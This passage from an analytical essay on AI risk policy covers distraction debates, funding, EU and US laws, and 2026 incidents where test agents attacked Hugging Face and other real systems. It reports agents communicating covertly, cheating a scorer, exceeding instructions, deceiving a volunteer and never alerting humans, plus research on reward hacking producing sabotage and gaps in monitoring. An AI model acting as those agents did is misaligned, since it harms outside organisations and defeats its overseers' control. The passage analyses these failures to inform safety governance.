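|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (significant) | – | +0.25 (significant) |
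| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (significant) | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means that the result held up after correction for the many hypotheses the two researchers tested. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more likely to think AI could do harm now. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

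The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the distraction argument best, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it, and deserves more weight because it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one per category. Its published figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

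These experiments measured people's views just after they read five headlines, so they do not show what a year of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate both extinction and biased hiring a ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon for AI has to choose whom to invite. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts.

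Stories about runaway machines could crowd stories about present harms out of the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage puts more weight than the research literature does on tangible social harms such as misinformation, misuse and economic damage. This suggests that the press has not neglected present harms, although it does not show what journalists would have covered if nobody had warned of extinction.

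Arvind Narayanan, who puts present harms first, wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong about the argument that long-term concerns distract from present harms. He had changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published, partly because he had seen safety and ethics campaigners benefit from each other's efforts even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

### Research effort

Researchers who study misalignment rarely work with those who study bias and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among authors with more than one paper and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

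Roytburg and Miller's evidence that the connection between the camps is fragile is weaker than it first appears. They point out that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random among the same authors, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as they would in most sciences. About half of the authors in the network had also used the vocabulary of both fields in their papers, so the camps overlap more than the headline figure suggests.

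Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at the content of papers instead. They collected 3,555, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, and had a language model score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They sorted the papers into four modes of engagement:

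- Radical confrontation (32 papers): the paper tries to discredit the other field.
- Disengagement (95.4 per cent of papers): the paper does not deal with the other field's positions.
- Compartmentalised coexistence (72 papers): the paper acknowledges both sets of concerns but does not work through where they conflict.
- Critical bridging (59 papers): the paper sets out the disagreements and looks for problems the fields can work on together.

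The 95.4 per cent figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether it was deliberate. A paper about why facial recognition makes more mistakes on people with dark skin counts as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss agents that resist shutdown. The smaller categories are also rough. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model, and they reached substantial agreement after reading its reasons and revising some of their own scores.

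Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field outright, some of them on the grounds that long-term concerns distract from present harms. But only about 1.5 per cent of ethics papers rejected safety research outright.

Two fields can be separate without one drawing resources from the other. Heart specialists and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, but nobody concludes that heart research has drained money from cancer research. Diversion would be a change over time, in which people left ethics for safety, or universities filled a post in one field that they would have filled in the other. Researchers who moved would often have co-authors in their old field, so a large migration should have made the two fields look more connected. Roytburg and Miller also counted almost equal numbers of papers using only ethics terms (2,959) and only safety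 terms (2,874). That balance depends on which conferences they chose, but it does not suggest that ethics has lost its researchers.

The separation may itself still do harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for joint work on shared problems, which doesn't require anyone to adopt the other side's philosophy. For example, researchers in both fields doubt that AI tests measure what they are meant to measure, and could develop common standards of evidence. They could also study how safeguards interfere with one another. Some methods for reducing toxic language have made models treat marginalised groups worse, which researchers on either side could miss if they worked alone. Joint work is scarcest on how individually safe AI systems can fail together, which only six of the papers that engaged with the other field discussed.

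Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, though they say it may be one of the main causes of the hostility between the fields.

### Money

Money is the most obviously limited of the four, but the evidence on it consists mostly of individual grants. The Ford Foundation has funded two of the best-known organisations working on present harms. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, which raised Ford's support from about $115,000 a year to about $440,000. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and in October 2025 a coalition that included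 Ford and the MacArthur Foundation announced another $500 million over five years.

Funding for safety research has also grown. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on existential risk, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Canada and Germany have since promised LawZero up to C$300 million. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites grant programmes from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute as examples of funding that went mainly to technical alignment work.

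The foundations in these examples do not overlap. Ford funds DAIR because of its interest in social justice, and if Open Philanthropy stopped funding alignment research, it would be unlikely to send the money to DAIR. Having different donors makes a direct transfer less likely, but talk of extinction could still have attracted some new donor who would otherwise have funded ethics work. A real trade-off is most likely in government, because the same treasury pays for safety institutes and for the regulators who handle discrimination complaints. Canada's contribution to LawZero could have paid for many investigators, though it is unclear whether Canada would have hired them.

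Cost differences can also make one field look favoured. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that a computational paper can in some cases cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A million dollars would fund five such studies at $200,000 each, or at least a thousand of the computational papers. Much research on present harms needs human participants. For example, testing whether doctors catch a chatbot's mistakes requires doctors. A donor who wanted to fund as many papers as possible would therefore favour technical safety work, even if they had no interest in extinction risk.

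### Laws on present harms and laws on frontier models

The distraction argument has some support in official agendas. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered potentially catastrophic dangers, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to other harms. The narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also fits the argument. But in the same week as the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the dangers of the most capable models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, undoing its gains for both sets of concerns.

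Europe at first seems to offer much stronger support for this claim, because the European Union delayed rules on present harms while its rules on frontier models went ahead. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which cover hiring, credit, education and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), on the original date the European Commission still gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the largest models must also address "systemic" risks, which include loss of control.

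The delay could have lasting effects because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt from them unless their design changes significantly (separate rules apply to public authorities). An employer could buy a hiring program in November 2027 and use it for years without the duties applying.

The people who postponed these duties gave reasons unrelated to extinction. The Council of the EU cites delays in preparing the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that when the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said standards and guidelines had to be ready first. The article also mentions reports of lobbying by American and European technology companies. The Decoder's *Europe's answer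 to AI regulation complexity* quotes an IT lawyer, Joerg Heidrich, who thought the original date practically impossible to meet. More critically, the law scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the language of competitiveness and "burden reduction" around the change and thinks the EU mostly gave itself more time.

Missing standards and industry pressure probably both contributed to the delay, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. The standards were late, but a company that dislikes a law can also cite late standards as a respectable reason for delaying it.

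The contrast between the two sets of European rules is also less sharp than it looks from the dates. The rules for general-purpose models were already on that timetable, and they require providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, much as Gebru and her colleagues demanded in 2023. Bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025. The regulation that delayed the high-risk duties also bans AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Legislators preoccupied with extinction would have had little reason to add this ban, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) presents as a response to harms AI already causes.

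Colorado is a clearer case of opponents defeating a law on present harms, and they left a better record of their reasons. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on discrimination by AI. Companies that used AI to help decide on jobs, mortgages or health care would have had to assess the AI's effects, manage the risks and take care to prevent discrimination. Industry and Governor Jared Polis soon objected that the law went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*.

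The legislature postponed the law, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) reports that xAI argued the law would force its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's view of fairness. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time it had tried to overturn a state AI law. It argued that preventing unequal outcomes would require companies to take race and sex into account, which would violate the Constitution. A judge suspended enforcement, and Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

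From January 2027, the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days, and keep records for three years. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) adds that people can ask for human review. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the original had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

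Musk supported the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and three years later his company xAI challenged a Colorado law on discrimination, a present harm. Someone who suspects that talk of catastrophe is a cover for business interests could point to this. But xAI's objections were about free speech, equal protection and interstate trade, and a company with no interest in existential risk could have made all of them. xAI did not argue that Colorado should focus on extinction risk instead of discrimination.

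Laws about catastrophic risks from frontier AI do not seem to have survived industry opposition better than laws about present harms. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. It would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass casualties and similar disasters. A year later he signed a milder law, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators in both California and Colorado began with duties to prevent harm and ended with duties to disclose information, although California's law concerned catastrophe and Colorado's concerned discrimination.

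Laws on discrimination also remain. AI Law Tracker lists an Illinois law on AI in employment as in force since January 2026, while New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027. Frontier laws may still be easier to pass because they apply to a few very large developers. Colorado's original law would have applied to employers, banks, insurers and hospitals across the state, all of which can complain to their representatives.

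The evidence from legislation therefore points to industry opposition and poor preparation much more than to fear of catastrophe. That fear could still have a less visible effect, such as leading a minister's office to assign its only AI specialist to the frontier bill.

### The data that would settle it

To test whether long-term risks draw public concern away from present harms, researchers need to ask people to rank risks against each other. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their first two studies to rank risks as well as rate them, and have deposited their data, so researchers could already check whether immediate harms fell in the ranking. A survey that followed the same people for a year or more could show whether their priorities changed after a major event such as the attack on Hugging Face.

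Career histories would show whether AI ethics has lost researchers to AI safety. A study could track everyone who published on AI ethics before 2023 and count how many had moved to safety research by 2026. It could also count moves from safety to ethics and record which field new doctoral students chose. A shift towards safety would support the distraction argument only if ethics also shrank, or grew more slowly than similar fields.

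To test whether existential risk draws funding from present harms, researchers could compare how each donor's grants changed after it began to fund work on existential risk with how grants changed at similar donors that never did. Total spending would not be enough. Rejected applications would also help, because lists of grants omit the projects that donors turned down.

Legislatures could publish how many hours their committees spent on each kind of AI bill, and lobbying registers can show who asked for a delay. In Europe, it would be especially useful to know how many officials have worked on general-purpose models and how many on high-risk standards since 2024. If the Commission moved staff from the standards to the models, concern about frontier AI may have helped cause the shortage that the Commission gave as its reason for the delay.

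## Do today's failures have the same causes as the feared ones?

Work on misalignment can help with present harms only if the two share causes. People who fear misalignment and people who blame careless companies now cite the same incidents, so it helps to ask what caused each one. The fault may lie in what the system learned to pursue, in the technical controls around it, or with the people responsible for it.

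Most incidents involve more than one of these causes, and listing them does not show which repair would have been enough. Two questions help with that. Would the harm still have happened if the system had been the same, but the controls and the people had met the standards of good practice? Would it still have happened if the controls and the people had been just as bad, but the system had pursued only what its developers intended?

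A failure can have two causes, where fixing either one would have prevented it. For example, a parked car might roll down a hill because the handbrake slipped and the driver had left it out of gear. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of that accident was due to the handbrake.

### The flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem over the weekend and began withdrawing the update by Monday.

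OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to training. Developers give a model a prompt, score its answers with several reward signals, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

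An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 9 points and a flattering one 7, while users give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 8.0 to 7.4. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.8 to 7.0. Two changes that each shifted 20 per cent of the weight to users' ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no comparison of models trained with and without the new signal.

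The checks before release also missed the problem. OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI put the favorable results ahead of their impression and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

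Better governance alone would probably have prevented the harm, since OpenAI could have trusted its testers or waited until it had a test for a risk its staff already knew about. A model that had learned to serve users' interests would also have prevented it. But the two remedies are hard to separate, because the people who chose the reward signals determined what the model learned.

Russell's argument begins with the same kind of fault, an objective that leaves out part of what people want, as in his example of social media recommenders. But GPT-4o did nothing to stay in service, and OpenAI could restore the previous version in about a day.

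### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were much closer to what Russell and Bengio fear. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group.

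OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and meant each agent to work alone without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking for the test.

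The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible, because nobody could break into the target program in the required way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The difficulty of the tasks may not explain all of that difference, because OpenAI also found that the agents driving the attack had used exceptional amounts of reasoning.

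The agents could have gotten a good score without attacking anyone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours they had a general way to cheat on the benchmark. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how that scorer worked so they could get around the check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

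An early account in Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents were just completing a task and may not have thought of it as cheating. METR later found strong evidence against this. Their task was to break into the target program only through a specified weakness. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and some wrote that attacking it was unethical. Even so, of the 533 agents that had already spent several hours exchanging messages, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. A few refused. No agent alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered doing so.

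METR's investigators had six days to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. They warn that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded causes in training and the quality of the safeguards from the investigation, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI.

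OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents were rewarded for cheating by probing the systems around their tasks, and did so increasingly often. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during such a run. OpenAI concluded that the rewards may have contributed to the attack. It could not be more definite because it observed a trend within training and did not compare the model with a similar one that never received those rewards.

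The controls were weaker than those on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's likelihood of attacking infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

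Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that people at OpenAI also missed several warnings. One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the messages meant, and the tests resumed within days. By the time OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

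Better governance would probably have prevented the attack, but OpenAI's figures make this look more certain than it is. The monitors it describes are its current ones, and it has had time to learn from the incident. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody acted effectively on what the team saw in May. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave some agents willing to attack. If 2 per cent of 20,000 would otherwise have attacked, four would remain, and a single agent started the exchange of messages that later drew in hundreds.

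A better-aligned model would have prevented the attack more directly, by stopping when it found its task was impossible. The same models could sometimes behave this way, since some agents refused to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to do so more reliably.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but Claude may never have encountered a real system in most runs, so the rate does not show how often it would attack one if it did.

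Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and had to break into a machine to find a piece of hidden information. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, meant that Claude did have internet access. It looked for its target, found real organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. The models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

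- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was in a real company's systems, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself, partly because the date was 2026, that everything was staged. The software ran on 15 real systems.
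- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Better governance alone would have prevented all of this, because it only required checking whether the test environment had an internet connection. Better alignment alone would have done less, because a model that wants to follow its developers' intentions can still attack a real company if they have told it that every company it meets is fictional. The research model stopped when it understood its mistake, but it had already broken in. Better alignment would mainly have limited the damage from Opus 4.7, which had the information it needed to stop.

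Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That description is convenient for a company that sells the models, but it fits most of the evidence, though it fits the evidence about Opus 4.7 least well. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to unacceptable lengths to publish its software, regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into this, since each model faced a different test. More advanced models may not be safer in general. OpenAI's research model was also new and highly capable, but it was unusually persistent in pursuing impossible tasks.

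### The British government's tests

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which an agent tried to deceive a volunteer on an open-source project. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

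Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining models took none. The difference between the models is less informative than it looks, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what the models could do at their most capable. It had not told them to avoid real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. But other agents acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. An impossible task can make misbehaviour more likely, but these runs suggest that agents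 can also misbehave when the task is solvable.

The failures of governance are easy to identify. AISI already restricted internet access more tightly in all its other evaluations, and it acknowledges that it was slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. The agents' actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of a general security alert on 28 July.

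Tighter limits on internet access would almost certainly have prevented the incident. Better alignment probably would have too, since an agent that cared about its developers' intentions would not invent people to deceive a volunteer. AISI is less sure, because it cannot yet tell when the agent understood that the volunteer was real. If the agent thought he was part of the exercise, the case resembles Anthropic's.

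### Whether learning to cheat makes a model worse in other ways

OpenAI's account suggests that rewards for cheating in training may have encouraged the behaviour that led to the attack. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research tested a similar idea in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

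Researchers took a language model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where these methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming scores. When they asked it about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to help with research on detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

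In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, so cheating itself did not explain most of the effect. One interpretation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, and that permission to cheat prevents this.

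Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks. A company that tested the model only in conversation could have missed the problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work, so their experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is in normal training. Many of their tests for misbehaviour were also artificial. The Hugging Face incident only partly fits their finding. OpenAI's agents cheated and broke into other companies' systems, but METR found that they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. The agents showed less sign of harmful aims than the model in the experiment.

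The study supports the view that today's failures and the feared ones can share a cause in training. It also places more responsibility for that cause on developers, because they choose which tasks to train on, whether to fix tasks that reward cheating, and what to tell the model about cheating.

### Systems that did what the organisation wanted

Better alignment would have done little to prevent many of the harms in earlier sections. Robodebt's program had no learned goal, so making it follow officials' intentions more faithfully would have changed nothing. Better governance, with officials heeding the legal advice, would have been enough to prevent the harm.

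Arguably, a program aligned with society as a whole would have refused to calculate the debts, which might have protected the victims. But the software would also have been overruling a government department, and people who fear losing control of AI have reason to be careful about building in that ability. Somebody would have to decide which orders a program may refuse, and that is a question of governance.

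The hiring program that prefers people who resemble past employees falls in between. Better alignment would help if the employer wanted the best applicants. If the employer was content to keep hiring the same kinds of people, the remedy is a law that forbids the result or a manager who rejects it.

| Case | What the system learned | Controls | People | Would better governance alone have prevented it? | Would better alignment alone have prevented it? |
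|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | To please users | No release test for flattery | Released it despite testers' doubts | Probably | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | To cheat and persist; training may have encouraged it | Usual safeguards and monitors not in use | Missed warnings from late May | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests | To complete the task; one model knowingly attacked a real company | Internet left on by mistake | Nobody checked the connection | Yes | Only in part |
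| AISI's tests | To complete the task, even by deception | Open internet, no live monitoring | Slow to reconsider the risk | Almost certainly | Probably, if the agents knew their targets were real |
| Robodebt | Nothing; officials set the rule | No effective human check | Used an unlawful method | Yes | No |

The answers in the last two columns are judgements, and much of the evidence for them comes from the companies' own accounts. "Better governance" is also a generous assumption in the agent cases, because it means that somebody applied the right precaution before the incident, when the need for it was less obvious.

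### Misalignment or ordinary negligence

People who fear misalignment can point out that the agents did several things their theory had predicted. Bengio and colleagues warned that systems trained on rewards might exploit those rewards, and OpenAI's agents spent days trying to exploit theirs. Russell argued that an agent would seek whatever helps with almost any goal, and some of the agents collected passwords and gained access to computers before they had a clear use for them. They also knowingly exceeded their instructions. Models from two developers behaved badly in tests run by different organisations, so one company's mistake cannot explain all of the bad behaviour.

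There was less evidence for other parts of the theory. METR saw little effort to deceive humans, and the agents did not resist when people ended their runs or cut off their access. Some volunteered to end their own runs early to get information for the others. This shows that a drive to survive was not behind the attack. It is also consistent with Russell's argument that an agent will protect itself only when surviving serves its goal, because many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of a good score.

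The argument that these failures were negligence starts with how basic they were. OpenAI had monitors but did not use them on these tests, Anthropic did not check an internet connection, and AISI let agents operate online with nobody watching. A report in Country News cited the AISI case as evidence of how lax the safeguards in agent testing are. The same could be said of the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal during training. On this view, companies gave powerful hacking tools impossible tasks and weak barriers, and any competent security engineer would have expected the result.

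A publicity stunt seems unlikely, because the victim went to law enforcement and AISI has no model to sell. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show how powerful the new models were.

The negligence reading correctly explains why nobody stopped the agents in time, but it is less convincing about why they misbehaved. Poor security does not explain why an agent would invent an identity to deceive a volunteer. The misalignment reading has the opposite weakness, because it treats the attack as a preview of systems that people cannot control, although controls that already existed would probably have contained it. I think both readings are true of the Hugging Face attack, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen once companies fix the obvious mistakes.

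Researchers could test those predictions by running the same model in a sealed environment with simulated companies. Some agents would get solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and some would be explicitly banned from acting on anything outside the task. Suppose 30 per cent of agents attack an outside company when the task is impossible and there is no ban. If almost none do so when the task is solvable and the ban is clear, careful test design removes most of the problem. If 20 per cent still do, the model has a tendency that better instructions will not fix.

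The 2026 incidents provide little evidence about agents that have both a solvable task and an explicit limit. OpenAI's agents had explicit limits but mostly impossible tasks, while some of AISI's agents had solvable tasks but no explicit ban. An experiment would also have to account for whether the model believes it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for one, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently there.

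A different experiment could test the role of training. OpenAI could train two copies of a model identically, except that one is never rewarded for cheating, and compare how often each attacks outside systems. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR could not test the research model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had taken it out of use and restricted access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's explanation.

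Developers could also publish how often their agents try to exceed their limits, including blocked attempts. OpenAI should have much of this data, since it now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with software tools. Counting blocked attempts matters because stronger barriers would reduce successful attacks under either reading. The negligence reading would gain support if attempts became rare once the tasks were solvable and the instructions clear. If agents kept trying at the same rate, people would be relying on the barriers to hold against each new model.

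## Can boards, audits and liability contain the risk of misalignment?

Known controls would probably have prevented most of the agent incidents of 2026, but nobody at the companies made sure that staff used them. Boards, auditors and courts can all press a company to enforce its controls. This is harder at a frontier developer than at an insurer that buys a claims model, because a misaligned model could do far more damage than its developer could pay for, and might hide its faults from anyone who checks it.

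### What a determined board could do

The directors of a frontier developer could decide that no agent may use the internet, even in a test, unless monitors are reading its reasoning and somebody is on duty to answer the alerts. They could also require a monthly report on how often agents tried to exceed their limits, and cut executives' bonuses if staff ignore the rule. The directors could do all this without understanding how a neural network works. Their rule would have covered the tests from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors but did not run them during those tests.

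Directors also approve budgets. OpenAI's search of its own logs would cost over $180 million a year at its current rate, which a company worth hundreds of billions can afford. If managers want to release a model that has done badly in tests, the board can stop them or replace the chief executive.

Outsiders can rarely act as quickly as AI companies or with as much information. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that because the companies know their models better than anyone, society has to work with them. Directors may also have a legal reason to act, since shareholders could argue that controlling its models is as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell.

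### The Accord, the Illinois audits and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- Controls: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
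- An internal team: its staff check that the controls and monitoring work, and that somebody fixes any problem they find.
- An external auditor or evaluator: an independent body makes the same checks from outside.
- A board committee: independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and see to it that managers act on them.

This arrangement might have helped in late May 2026, when a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The internal team would have had to follow up on the warning, and directors could have asked what was done about it.

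Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. It does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so companies can choose their own.

Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committee is weaker. Reuters quotes it as saying that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by the January date. The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

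Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the act's main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades oversight. Covering internal use is important because the Hugging Face attack began in internal testing. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a controlled test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

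The annual audits start in 2028 as well. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. They assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has some force, since financial auditors rely on accounting rules that took decades to develop. But even without a theory of alignment, an auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

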